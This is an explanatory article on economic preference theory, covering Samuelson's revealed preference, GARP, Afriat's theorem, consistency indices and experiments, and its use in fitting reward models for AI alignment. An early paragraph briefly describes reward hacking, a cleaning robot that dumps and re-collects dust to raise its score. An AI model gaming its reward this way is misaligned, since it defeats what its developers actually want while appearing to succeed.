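# Economic preference theory and AI value alignment, from Samuelson's revealed preference to the present

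## Preference, utility and choice in economics

Economic preference theory is the study of how people rank their options and how an observer can infer that ranking from their choices. AI value alignment is the effort to build artificial intelligence systems that act as people want them to. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through their purchases alone, without asking what went on in their heads. Economists turned his proposal into a method of inferring what people want from what they choose, and AI researchers have since borrowed that method, with many of its formulas and assumptions, to decide what an AI system should aim at.

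Alignment is a problem because developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. A language model, for instance, first learns to continue text, and its developers then usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks as they wish. Much of that further training relies on a reward function, a rule that gives each answer or action a numerical score, called a reward. Training adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common, even if the rule leaves out something the developers care about. A cleaning robot rewarded for every gram of dust it picks up, for example, can raise its score by emptying its bag on the carpet and picking up the same dust again.

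Nobody knows how to write a rule that scores answers to arbitrary questions. A good answer should be true, relevant, tactful and not too long, but how much each quality matters depends on the question. People can often tell which of two answers is better, though, just as a shopper can choose what to buy without being able to state a formula for her tastes. So developers collect these choices and use them to fit a reward model, which scores answers by estimating their reward. This makes sense only if something like a stable ranking lies behind the choices and an observer can turn that ranking into numbers. Economists have argued about both conditions for most of a century.

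### Rankings and the numbers that stand for them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent ranks one thing above another. Suppose Ana can have soup, a sandwich or a salad for lunch. For options x and y, x ≽ y means that Ana ranks x at least as high as y. She strictly prefers x to y, written x ≻ y, if x ≽ y but not y ≽ x. If both hold, she is indifferent between them. Her preference relation is the set of all these comparisons.

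Economists usually assume that a preference relation is complete and transitive. Completeness means that Ana can compare any two options, so x ≽ y, y ≽ x, or both. Transitivity means that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. If Ana is choosing among soup, a sandwich and salad, and there are no ties, she has three pairs to compare and two possible answers for each, which makes eight patterns. Six of them rank the options from best to worst. The other two are cycles (soup over sandwich, sandwich over salad, salad over soup, and the reverse), which transitivity rules out.

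It is not obvious that people's preferences are complete or transitive. Someone who knows her favourite among five objects does not need to rank the other four. She may also be unable to say, even after long thought, whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample to transitivity in which each coffee cup in a row has one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste the difference one grain makes is indifferent between each cup and the next, but clearly prefers the first cup to the thousandth.

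The best-known argument on the other side is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she likes. A dealer gives her C for her A, then B for C, then A for B, which leaves her with the stamp she started with and 30 cents poorer. The argument assumes that she will keep paying for swaps regardless of what has happened before. A collector who notices the pattern and refuses the next offer loses little, so the money pump is better evidence that circular preferences are awkward to act on than that they are ruinous.

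With a finite set of options, a complete and transitive ranking is all that anyone needs to assign numbers, with a higher number for a more preferred option. Such an assignment is a utility function. It is ordinal if only the order of the numbers has meaning, and then any transformation that keeps the order does equally well. Say that Ana ranks soup over the sandwich and the sandwich over the salad:

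| Numbering | Soup | Sandwich | Salad | Average of soup and salad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Squared | 9 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Square root | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.37 |

All three rows fit Ana's ranking of the three lunches, but that ranking does not determine whether she would trade a guaranteed sandwich for a coin toss between soup and salad. Going by the averages, she would be indifferent, take the toss, or keep the sandwich, depending on the row.

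To build a cardinal utility scale, on which the differences between numbers are meaningful as well as their order, an observer has to ask about gambles. Suppose Ana prefers soup to a sandwich and a sandwich to salad. If she is indifferent between the sandwich and a gamble with an 80% chance of soup and a 20% chance of salad, then setting soup at 1 and salad at 0 puts the sandwich at 0.8. The step from salad to sandwich is then four times the step from sandwich to soup. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. Frank Ramsey worked out the idea in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its standard form in 1944. In both versions the preferences come first and the numbers only represent them, which reverses how economists originally thought about utility.

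### From pleasure to indifference curves

The economists who first based a theory of demand on utility, among them William Stanley Jevons in 1871, understood utility as a quantity of feeling. They held that different baskets of goods gave a person different amounts of pleasure, and that people bought accordingly. D. Wade Hands (2007), in *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory*, describes how economists moved away from this foundation. By the early twentieth century, scientists no longer accepted introspection as a form of observation, critics were attacking the psychology of pleasure and pain, and economists wanted a theory that did not depend on that psychology.

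The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto showed how economics could do without measurable utility. The standard English account is Hicks and Allen's *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value* (1934). Anyone who knows a person's utility function can deduce her scale of preferences, but they can't deduce the function from the scale. Her successive positions on the scale can be numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, and nothing she does will be evidence for one series over the other. Pareto therefore kept only the scale. With two goods, it can be drawn as a map of indifference curves, each of which joins the baskets that a person likes equally well.

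Rescaling a utility function without changing how it ranks baskets changes the marginal utilities but not their ratio. Suppose a person's utility from x loaves and y cheeses is xy, and she has 2 loaves and 6 cheeses. A little more bread adds utility at a rate of 6 per loaf, and a little more cheese at a rate of 2 per cheese. These rates are the marginal utilities. Squaring the function leaves her ranking of baskets the same but raises the rates to 144 and 48. Their ratio is 3 in both cases, which means she would need three cheeses per loaf to make up for a small loss of bread. Hicks and Allen named this ratio the marginal rate of substitution and rebuilt the theory on it. A shopper has done as well as she can when the ratio equals the ratio of the prices, which here means that a loaf costs three times as much as a cheese.

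Economists had to give up the doctrine that each further loaf of bread adds less utility than the one before. With the utility function xy, the marginal utility of bread stays constant as loaves are added. It rises if one squares the function and falls if one takes the square root, yet all three functions represent the same preferences. Hicks and Allen replaced the doctrine with the condition that the more bread a person has already traded for cheese, the more cheese she needs in exchange for the next loaf. Economists also had to give up comparing utility between people. If one person's numbers are this arbitrary, the sum of two people's numbers is meaningless, which has been a problem ever since for anyone who wants to combine preferences.

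### Samuelson's two papers

In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), Samuelson argued that the ordinalists had not gone far enough and that modern analysis still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". The ordinalists had rejected utility because nobody can know it by introspection, but nobody can know the slope of an indifference curve that way either. As far as he could see, the only reason to believe that the substitution rate behaves as Hicks and Allen required was that the assumption led to plausible market demand, which makes the argument circular.

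Samuelson proposed to start from purchases. In an addendum that Wong quotes, he wrote that the theory could rest on three postulates. The one that lasted requires choices to be consistent. Suppose loaves cost £1 and cheeses £2, so a shopper with £10 can buy either 4 loaves and 3 cheeses or 6 loaves and 2 cheeses. If she buys the first basket, she must never, at any other prices, buy the second when she can afford the first. The condition refers only to prices and quantities. Economists now call it the weak axiom of revealed preference.

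Ten years later, Samuelson put the same idea to a different use in *Consumption Theory in Terms of Revealed Preference* (1948), writing that "the individual guinea-pig, by his market behaviour, reveals his preference pattern", provided there is a consistent pattern to reveal. The Oxford economist Ian Little had just proved that, for two goods, enough well-chosen observations of prices and purchases trace out the equivalent of an ordinary indifference curve, and Samuelson offered a second proof. The intuition is that if a shopper always buys until her substitution rate equals the price ratio, the prices at which she buys a basket give the slope of her indifference curve at that basket. With enough of these slopes, one can draw the curve.

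With three or more goods, the slopes may not fit together into indifference surfaces, a difficulty that Hicks and Allen had left to a footnote, and the weak axiom does not exclude circles of three or more baskets. Hendrik Houthakker dealt with this in 1950 by forbidding circles of any length, a condition called the strong axiom of revealed preference. He showed that a shopper who obeys the strong axiom buys exactly as if she were maximising an ordinal utility function, so the new theory and the old one have the same implications for demand.

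So a project that began by getting rid of utility had become a way of recovering it. Historians still argue about whether Samuelson had changed his mind. Stanley Wong, in *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory* (1978), finds at least three incompatible accounts in Samuelson's writings of what problem the theory was meant to solve. Hands (2014), who went through Samuelson's archive with this question in mind, argues in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory* that revealed preference is a broad framework containing several sharply different theories. The 1938 note was meant to replace talk of utility, while the 1948 paper is closer to a method for measuring it, which presupposes that there is something to measure. After Houthakker, many economists saw the aim as the logical one of matching axioms about preferences with axioms about demand. AI researchers have mostly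 adopted the measurement approach. Samuelson's original reasons for distrusting utility do not support their work, because a reward model is effectively a utility function.

In *The Road to Rationalization*, Hands cautions that economists moved from pleasure to rankings, and then from rankings to choices, partly to bring the theory closer to what can be observed, but they did not agree at any stage on what its observable content was.

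Samuelson and Houthakker studied shoppers, who choose among the things they can afford at given prices. Between 1959 and 1971, Kenneth Arrow, Marcel Richter and Amartya Sen extended the theory to choices from any menu of options, such as candidates, jobs or medical treatments. In this general form, revealed preference is the inference that an option chosen when another was available ranks at least as high as the other. Larger menus also make circular choices easier to detect. Suppose Ana picks soup over the sandwich, the sandwich over the salad, and the salad over soup. If someone then offers her all three, whichever she takes, she passes over something she previously chose ahead of it. A person who compares two answers from a language model is choosing from a menu of two without prices, so this general version of the theory applies to her.

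### What the word "preference" refers to

All of this leaves open what a preference is. On the behaviourist reading, "Ana prefers soup to salad" summarises her choices: she takes the soup when offered both. On the mentalist reading, it describes a state of mind that, together with her beliefs, causes her to take the soup.

Behaviourists can point out that choices are most of the data economists have. A theory that is only about choices doesn't depend on psychologists agreeing about how people decide, and it applies to a firm or a committee as readily as to a person. But Hands argues in a 2012 chapter, according to its abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work, that "preference", "utility" and to some extent even "choice" in contemporary revealed preference theory depart radically from their everyday meanings.

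Mentalists reply that people sometimes choose an option they rank lower. A man who spoons salt into his coffee, thinking it is sugar, does not prefer salty coffee, and an observer must know what he believed to infer what he prefers. The behaviourist can redescribe the option as "the white stuff he took for sugar", but that description refers to his belief. Mentalists also complain that if preferences are only patterns of choice, they cannot explain choices, because "she took the soup because she prefers it" would mean only "she took the soup because she takes the soup". This objection seems weaker than the first, since fitting a single act into a wider pattern does explain something about it, though less than naming a cause would.

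Mentalism also takes different forms. Sen distinguished preference as choice from preference as expected benefit to oneself. Hausman (2012), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, dismisses the second before he turns to the first. The dismissal is reasonable, since people knowingly choose things that do them no good, for the sake of others or on principle. A looser position identifies a preference by its role in producing behaviour and leaves open what in the brain plays that role. This position keeps much of what attracted economists to behaviourism while still treating preferences as causes of behaviour.

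According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists largely did not follow Samuelson in defining preferences as choices, and a psychological reading of ordinal preference now seems to be dominant, though philosophers still dispute it. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, an article in a handbook of economic methodology, argues that economic models cannot avoid mental preferences, and that economists should consider models in which a choice is evidence of something other than a preference for the chosen thing. For example, if a diner always orders the first dish on the menu, the order shows which dish was listed first rather than which dish the diner prefers.

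The difference matters in practice for someone training an AI system. If preferences are summaries of choices, a reward model that correctly predicts which answer people will pick has fully captured their preferences. If choices instead result from preferences combined with false beliefs, habits and slips, the same model has learned all of these together, and predicting choices more accurately will not separate the preferences from the rest.

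## Testing whether choices are consistent

Before inferring a ranking from someone's choices, an observer should check that a single ranking could have produced them. For purchases, this requires only a list of what the person bought and the prices at the time. The check assumes that she spent her whole budget, so the cost of what she bought is the most she could have spent.

Take a shopper who buys bread and cheese on two days. On Monday a loaf costs £2 and a cheese £1, and she buys 4 loaves and 2 cheeses. On Tuesday the prices have swapped, and she buys 2 loaves and 4 cheeses. The observer works out what each basket would have cost on each day:

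| | Monday's basket (4 loaves, 2 cheeses) | Tuesday's basket (2 loaves, 4 cheeses) |
|---|---|---|
| At Monday's prices | £10 (bought) | £8 |
| At Tuesday's prices | £8 | £10 (bought) |

On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's basket and £2 worth of extra food, so by choosing Monday's basket she reveals a strict preference for it. On Tuesday she reveals the opposite preference. If she always prefers more food to less, no single ranking fits both purchases.

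Now suppose she had bought 2 loaves and 6 cheeses on Monday, and 6 loaves and 2 cheeses on Tuesday. Each basket costs £10 on the day she bought it and £14 on the other day. The £10 she spent each day would not have bought the other basket, so the purchases cannot contradict each other, and they pass the test. They also don't show which basket she prefers.

With a longer list, the observer also has to follow chains of purchases. Write pᵗ for the prices at purchase t, xᵗ for the basket, and pᵗ·xˢ for what basket s would have cost at those prices. The shopper directly reveals a preference for xᵗ over xˢ if pᵗ·xᵗ ≥ pᵗ·xˢ, and a strict one if the inequality is strict. The observer marks t over s for every preference revealed this way. Whenever she has marked t over s and s over r, she also marks t over r, and she repeats this until she can add no more marks. Finally, she looks for a marked pair,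 t over s, where xᵗ was strictly cheaper than xˢ when the shopper bought xˢ. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, describe a fast version by the economist Hal Varian, who used a standard algorithm to complete the chains. For 25 purchases, that algorithm needs about 15,600 elementary checks, which a computer finishes almost instantly.

### What each axiom forbids

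Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) forbids only contradictory pairs, such as the bread and cheese purchases. Houthakker's strong axiom (SARP) forbids longer circles as well. With two goods every circle contains a contradictory pair, so an example needs at least three. Suppose a shopper has £2 a day and buys a single item each time:

| | Loaf | Cheese | Jar of olives | She buys |
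|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £2 | £1 | £3 | the loaf |
| Tuesday | £3 | £2 | £1 | the cheese |
| Wednesday | £1 | £3 | £2 | the olives |

Suppose a shopper buys bread when she could have bought cheese, cheese when she could have bought olives, and olives when she could have bought bread. Each time, the third item was too expensive, so no two of these purchases contradict each other. The purchases satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference but violate the strong axiom, because together they form a cycle.

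The strong axiom also excludes some harmless choices. If bread and cheese both cost £1, a shopper with £10 might take 6 loaves and 4 cheeses one day and 4 loaves and 6 cheeses the next. She could have bought either basket on both days, so her choices form a circle under the strong axiom, although she may be indifferent between the two. The generalized axiom (GARP) allows for indifference by forbidding only circles in which at least one of the preferences is strict. Samuelson's version of the weak axiom also excludes this case, but many economists now use a version that allows ties.

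Circles of choices in which no two choices contradict each other seem to be uncommon in practice. In the experiment on risk and uncertainty in *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), everyone who violated GARP also violated the weak axiom, and only 16% of subjects had a GARP violation that did not contain a weak-axiom violation. In that experiment, checking only pairs of choices would have identified the same people as inconsistent.

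### Afriat's theorem

Samuelson and Houthakker assumed that an observer could see what a shopper would buy at every possible combination of prices and income. Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 what can be learned from a finite list of purchases. He had to exclude one trivial case, because someone who is indifferent among all baskets could buy anything, so total indifference fits every list. The theorem therefore concerns preferences that are locally non-satiated, meaning that close to any basket there is another that the shopper strictly prefers. In the form proved by Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, four statements about a list of purchases are equivalent:

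1. Some locally non-satiated preference relation ranks each basket she bought at least as high as everything she could then afford.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers uᵗ and positive numbers λᵗ, one of each per purchase, such that uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗpᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ) for every pair of purchases s and t.
4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function gives each basket she bought at least as much utility as anything she could then afford.

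A shopper who always takes the best basket she can afford will satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), provided that every basket has a better one close to it. Any other basket she could afford ranks no higher than the one she chose. A basket that costs less than she spent ranks strictly lower, because close to it there is a better one that she could also have afforded. If her choices violated GARP, they would form a circle in which each basket ranks at least as high as the next and one ranks strictly higher, so the first basket would have to rank above itself, which is impossible.

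The converse is less obvious. In the third statement, uᵗ stands for the utility of basket t and λᵗ for the utility of an extra pound at the time. The inequality means that another basket can be better than basket t by at most the value of the extra money it would have cost. An observer can find suitable numbers by working down from the purchases at the top of the revealed ranking, setting uᵗ for each new purchase low enough to satisfy the inequalities for the purchases above it. The baskets above it all cost more than the shopper was spending at the time, since otherwise she would have revealed a preference for the new basket over them. A large enough λᵗ therefore allows for their higher utilities. Baskets joined by a circle of ties get the same u. The procedure would fail only on a circle containing a strict preference, and GARP excludes those. The observer can then build a utility function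 from these numbers, which gives the fourth statement, and the fourth implies the first.

According to Afriat's theorem, if any locally non-satiated preference fits a finite list of purchases, a concave utility function fits it too. Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, calls this the theorem's best-known implication. A concave utility function has indifference curves of the shape that Hicks and Allen required. Samuelson had complained that economists had no good evidence for this shape, and the theorem implies that no finite list of purchases at fixed prices could count against it. Demuynck and Hjertstrand note that the shape does become testable with quantity discounts or other non-linear prices.

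GARP also puts no limit on what the shopper wants. A shopper who spends all her money on rope will pass, as will one who follows a crude rule, such as always spending half her money on each of two goods, whether or not the rule reflects what she likes.

### Scoring a near miss

A single inconsistent choice in 25 purchases is enough to fail GARP, so economists usually also report how serious the violations are. The most common measure is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). The observer picks a number e between 0 and 1 and counts a preference as revealed only if the other basket would have cost no more than e times what the shopper spent. Lowering e removes comparisons in which the other basket would have cost nearly as much as the shopper spent. The CCEI is the highest e at which the purchases pass.

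In the bread and cheese example, each rejected basket cost £8 out of a budget of £10. For any e above 0.8, both strict preferences remain and still contradict each other. At 0.8, the comparisons become ties, which GARP allows, so the CCEI is 0.8.

The money pump index, which Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed in 2011, measures how much a trader could earn from the inconsistency. He could buy 4 loaves and 2 cheeses at Tuesday's prices for £8 and sell them to the shopper at Monday's prices for £10. He could also buy 2 loaves and 4 cheeses at Monday's prices for £8 and sell them to her at Tuesday's for £10. His £4 profit divided by her £20 total spending gives an index of 0.2. If her choices contain more than one circle, the index is the average across them.

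Two other measures give different numbers for the same purchases. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of the choices that are consistent with one another, here one out of two, or 0.5. The minimum cost index is the lowest cost of removing enough comparisons to break every circle, as a share of total spending. Here, removing one comparison costs £2 out of £20, so the index is 0.1.

Researchers often say that a shopper with a CCEI of 0.8 wasted 20% of her money, and Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, puts it in much the same way. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste means spending more than necessary for the same benefit, and there is no obvious measure of benefit here because no utility function fits the purchases. If the benefit is just having the same baskets, the 20% figure can be wrong. In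 his example, the CCEI is 0.8, but the shopper could have bought both baskets for 35% less by buying each at the other's prices.

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend a more careful reading of the CCEI, as a measure of how nearly the shopper minimises the cost of reaching her utility targets. If the CCEI is 0.8, there is a utility function on which she could never have done better while spending over 20% less. This is an upper limit on her inefficiency according to one possible utility function, and she may have wasted much less. Echenique accepts this reading and recommends that applied papers adopt its wording.

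Echenique has a second objection, which the rewording does not answer. Suppose that Alice and Bob have the same two sets of tastes. Alice acts on the first set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates between them. Most people would call Alice more consistent, yet at the prices he chooses, both have a CCEI of 0.8. In another of his examples, the person whose two sets of tastes are further apart gets the higher score. A CCEI can therefore mislead us about which of two people is more rational, and treating a rise from 0.5 to 0.55 as equal to a rise from 0.8 to 0.85 is even less safe.

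The objection depends partly on whether inconsistent choices reflect error or a change in tastes. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) shows how the same pair of purchases can be read either as inefficient shopping with fixed tastes or as efficient shopping with changed tastes. The paper favours the first reading because an observer can measure inefficiency from prices and quantities alone. That convenience does not make error a more likely explanation than a change in tastes.

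The CCEI can equal 1 even when the purchases violate GARP. Suppose the shopper buys 4 loaves and 1 cheese on Monday for £9, when 3 of each would have cost the same. On Tuesday she buys 3 of each for £9, when Monday's basket would have cost £6. Her purchases violate GARP, but lowering e below 1 by any amount removes the tie between Monday's two baskets, and so removes the contradiction. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), which proposes the same tests for language models, proves that this almost never happens if prices are drawn at random from a continuous range and people spend their whole budgets.

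There is no principled cut-off score below which an observer should reject utility maximisation. Varian suggested 0.95, "perhaps for sentimental reasons", since statisticians use the same number. He applied it to 38 long-term patients in a New York state hospital, who earned tokens and spent them on things like cigarettes, candy and clothes. Researchers halved and doubled the prices over seven weeks. Nine patients violated GARP. Only 14 of the weekly baskets were less than fully efficient by his measure, and 12 of those were at least 93% efficient.

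### How easy the test is to pass

A high pass rate is informative only if the test is hard to pass by accident. In 1987, Stephen Bronars proposed measuring this by simulating people who choose at random from what they can afford and counting how many fail. He defined the power of the test as the share who fail.

The two days of bread and cheese make a very weak test. If the shopper picks a random point on each day's budget line, there is a one-in-three chance that she could also have afforded Monday's basket on Tuesday, and the same chance that she could have afforded Tuesday's on Monday. She contradicts herself only if both are true, so the power is one in nine. The shopper who bought 2 loaves and 6 cheeses and then 6 and 2 passed, but eight out of nine random shoppers would have too. Tolerating scores down to 0.9 would cut the power further, from 11% to about 7%.

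Predictive success is the share of subjects who pass a test minus the share of random choosers who would pass it. If every subject passed the two-day test, its predictive success would be 1 − 8/9, or about 0.11. If the test had no power, so that every random chooser passed too, its predictive success would be zero.

Experimenters make these tests more likely to detect inconsistent choices by giving people many budgets whose lines cross. Household data used to be poor for this purpose because market prices vary little and incomes tend to rise over time. If a shopper can afford more each year, her budget lines may never cross, in which case the test could not detect any inconsistency in her choices.

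Random choice is also a weak benchmark, since few people shop at random. Laurens Cherchye and colleagues developed a stricter one, which keeps each person's own spending shares but shuffles them among the budgets. Someone who spends roughly half her money on meat every month might get a high CCEI however her shares are shuffled. Her choices are evidence of utility maximisation only if they score better in their true order than in almost all the shuffled ones.

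Echenique points out that simulating random choosers cannot reveal every difference between two tests. He describes two price lists that are equally hard for random choosers, but a person who switches between two fixed sets of tastes scores about 0.2 on one and has no violations on the other. Scores from experiments with different budgets are therefore hard to compare, even if the experimenters report the same power.

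### How consistent people are

Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001), in *GARP for Kids*, tested 31 second graders (aged about 7), 42 sixth graders (about 11) and 55 undergraduates in Oregon. Each participant saw 11 lists of three to seven bundles of potato chips and fruit juice, and circled the best bundle on each list. The experimenters then picked one list and gave the participant the bundle circled on it, so everyone had a reason to choose carefully. The session was short enough that tastes were unlikely to change.

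The average 7-year-old made 4.3 choices that were involved in a violation, compared with 2.1 for 11-year-olds, 2.0 for undergraduates and 8.9 for simulated random choosers. About a quarter of the 7-year-olds had no violations, compared with over 60% of each older group. Even young children therefore choose far more consistently than chance, and on this test the improvement stops by about age 11. According to the paper's abstract, mathematical ability was not correlated with choosing rationally.

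The experimenters had first tried economics graduate students and faculty as the adult comparison group, but these participants recognised the test. They said afterwards that they had cared more about avoiding embarrassing violations than about getting the snacks they liked. Most picked bundles at the ends of the lists, a rule they knew would satisfy GARP. Their choices were consistent, but may not have reflected their actual preferences for chips and juice.

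Tests with more goods or more crossing budgets can produce quite different rates of GARP violations. Harbaugh and colleagues compare two studies of students. In one, 9% of 142 participants violated GARP when dividing money with another person under eight budgets. In the other, 57% of 42 participants violated it when choosing among eight goods under ten budgets.

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013), the best-known study of adults, reports an online experiment with 1,182 members of a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each participant divided points between two accounts 25 times, knowing that only one account would pay out and that each was equally likely to be picked. The exchange rate between the accounts varied from round to round and worked like a price, since putting more money in one account meant giving up money in the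 other. At the end, the computer picked one round, and the participant received the payout from that round in euros.

Younger participants and those with higher incomes or more education were more consistent. Among households with similar incomes, education, occupations and family structures, those whose financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher on consistency had 15–19% more wealth. The estimate hardly changed when Choi and colleagues added measures related to constraints, preferences and beliefs that they could not observe directly, and they reported the same range in the version published in 2014. They conclude that the experiment captures a general ability to make good decisions. However, the study is correlational, so something else that makes people both careful in experiments and wealthy could also explain the result.

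If there is such a general ability, people who are consistent in an experiment should also be consistent when they shop. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested this with 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They had each customer's purchases of meat and vegetables for every month of 2019 and 2020, and gave the same people 22 choices much like those in the Dutch experiment. The average scores in these studies are close together:

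| Group | Choices per person | Average CCEI |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon 7-year-olds | 11 lists of snacks | 0.93 |
| Oregon 11-year-olds | 11 lists of snacks | 0.96 |
| Oregon undergraduates | 11 lists of snacks | 0.94 |
| Dutch panel | 25 divisions of points | 0.88 |
| Chinese shoppers, experiment | 22 divisions of tokens | 0.94 |
| Chinese shoppers, supermarket | 24 months of groceries | 0.95 |

The scores don't show that American second graders are more rational than Dutch adults, because the budgets and the difficulty of the task differed. Within each setting, though, the scores are well above chance. Only 1.5% of simulated random choosers scored above 0.9 in the Chinese experiment, and only 6.2% did in the supermarket.

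Chen and colleagues found essentially no correlation between customers' scores in the experiment and in the supermarket. They got the same result with the money pump, Houtman–Maks and minimum cost indices, so it is not specific to the CCEI. In a second experiment, with 302 other customers, scores for dividing money between risky accounts correlated moderately with scores for dividing it with a stranger (0.41) and for choosing between ham and tomatoes (0.31). Consistency seems to carry over between experimental tasks, but not from experiments to supermarket shopping.

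This may be partly because the supermarket scores are a poor measure of any stable trait in the shopper. For customers with four years of records, scores from different periods correlated at only 0.11 to 0.19, which limits how closely the scores can correlate with any other measure. The researchers also had to treat meat as a single good, priced at the average shelf price per kilogram of what the customer bought, so if she switched to better cuts one month, meat would appear to have become more expensive. The test also assumes that tastes stayed the same for two years, a period that here included the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

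The shuffling test supports the same conclusion. By the usual 5% standard, 77% of the customers counted as approximate utility maximisers in the experiment, but only 23% did on their meat and vegetable purchases, even though their CCEI on those purchases averaged 0.95. For most of these shoppers, the high score could have come from steady spending habits, so their grocery purchases are weak evidence that they were maximising a fixed utility function.

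## Recovering a utility from choices

If a shopper's purchases satisfy GARP, at least one utility function fits them, and an observer can write one down. The shopper in the earlier example bought 2 loaves and 6 cheeses on Monday, when a loaf cost £2 and a cheese £1, and 6 loaves and 2 cheeses on Tuesday, when the prices had swapped. She spent £10 each day, and the other day's basket would have cost £4 more.

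Write u_M and u_T for the utilities of the two baskets, and λ_M and λ_T for the multipliers on the two days. Afriat's inequalities are then:

- u_T ≤ u_M + 4λ_M
- u_M ≤ u_T + 4λ_T

Either basket's utility may exceed the other's by up to four times a positive multiplier, so Monday's basket can be better than Tuesday's, worse, or equally good.

The observer can use these numbers to assign utilities to baskets the shopper never bought. To prove Afriat's theorem, Dziewulski and colleagues define the utility of a basket x as the smallest value of uᵗ + λᵗpᵗ·(x − xᵗ) across the purchases t. With both utilities at 0 and both multipliers at 1, the utility of a basket of b loaves and c cheeses is the smaller of 2b + c − 10 and b + 2c − 10. Every basket she could afford on Monday has a utility of 0 or less, and the one she bought has a utility of exactly 0, so the function explains Monday's purchase.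 It explains Tuesday's in the same way.

Other numbers work just as well. Keeping both multipliers at 1, here are three choices of utilities and what each implies she would buy with £8 if loaves and cheeses both cost £1:

| Monday's basket | Tuesday's basket | Which she prefers | Predicted purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | neither | 4 loaves, 4 cheeses |
| 0 | 3 | Tuesday's | 5.5 loaves, 2.5 cheeses |
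| 3 | 0 | Monday's | 2.5 loaves, 5.5 cheeses |

All three functions fit her purchases perfectly, but they disagree about which basket she prefers and what she will do next.

### Varian's bounds

In 1982, Hal Varian showed how to work out what the purchases imply without choosing a single utility function. Suppose again that the shopper has £8 and everything costs £1, so she can just afford either of her old baskets. If she bought fewer than 2 loaves and spent the rest on cheese, her new basket would have cost less than £10 on Monday. She would then be choosing it over Monday's basket, which she had already revealed she prefers. By the same reasoning, she cannot buy more than 6 loaves without contradicting Tuesday's choice. An observer can therefore predict only that she will buy between 2 and 6 loaves.

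Varian also put bounds on indifference curves. Suppose we compare a basket of 5 loaves and 3 cheeses with one of 1 loaf and 4 cheeses, neither of which she has bought. The first basket is a weighted average of the two she did buy, so at any prices at least one of those two costs no more than it does. If she ever bought the first basket, she would therefore reveal that she likes it at least as much as one of her old baskets. She strictly prefers both old baskets to the second basket, which would have cost £6 on Monday and £9 on Tuesday, so Varian's method ranks the first basket above the second. The indifference curve through a given basket can run anywhere between the baskets that the method ranks above that basket and those it ranks below.

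This reasoning assumes there are prices at which she would buy the larger basket. Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2016) point out in *Non-Parametric Bounds for Non-Convex Preferences* that this need not be true. It holds if her preferences are convex, meaning that she likes an average of two equally good baskets at least as much as either. Someone who enjoys a basket of mostly bread or mostly cheese, but not an even mixture, might not buy the mixture at any prices.

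In one of their examples, an investor divides her money between two equally likely states of the world. She values a portfolio at the square root of its larger payoff plus a quarter of the square root of its smaller one. Applied to two of her choices, Varian's method implies that she prefers a safe payoff of 1.39 to a portfolio that pays 0.39 or 1.81. She actually prefers the risky portfolio, which she values at 1.50, compared with 1.47 for the safe payoff.

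Halevy and colleagues propose bounds that assume only that more is better. These bounds are safer but wider, and on the bread and cheese data they would not rank the two unbought baskets. By Afriat's theorem, purchases at fixed prices cannot show which bounds to use, so an observer has to offer other kinds of menus, such as a direct choice between two baskets.

Estimating how purchases vary with income can narrow the bounds. Blundell, Browning and Crawford (2008), in *Best Nonparametric Bounds on Demand Responses*, used such estimates to derive the tightest possible bounds on how consumers respond to price changes. The estimates let a researcher predict what a consumer would have bought at Monday's prices with a slightly larger or smaller budget, and choose the budget that makes the comparison most informative.

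### Gambles and expected utility

Even a perfectly known indifference map would give only an ordinal utility. For a cardinal one, the observer needs choices between gambles, and those choices have to obey some further rules. Write pA + (1−p)C for a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem rests on four axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, applied to lotteries, and the others are:

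- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, some probability p makes her indifferent between B and pA + (1−p)C.
- Independence: A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C, for any lottery C and any p above zero.

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if she ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function on outcomes. This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

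The standard gamble uses the theorem to measure utility. A patient with chronic back pain considers an operation that will either cure her or leave her paralysed. Her doctor varies the chance of a cure until, at 0.7, she is indifferent between the operation and living with the pain. If a cure has utility 1 and paralysis 0, living with the pain has utility 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

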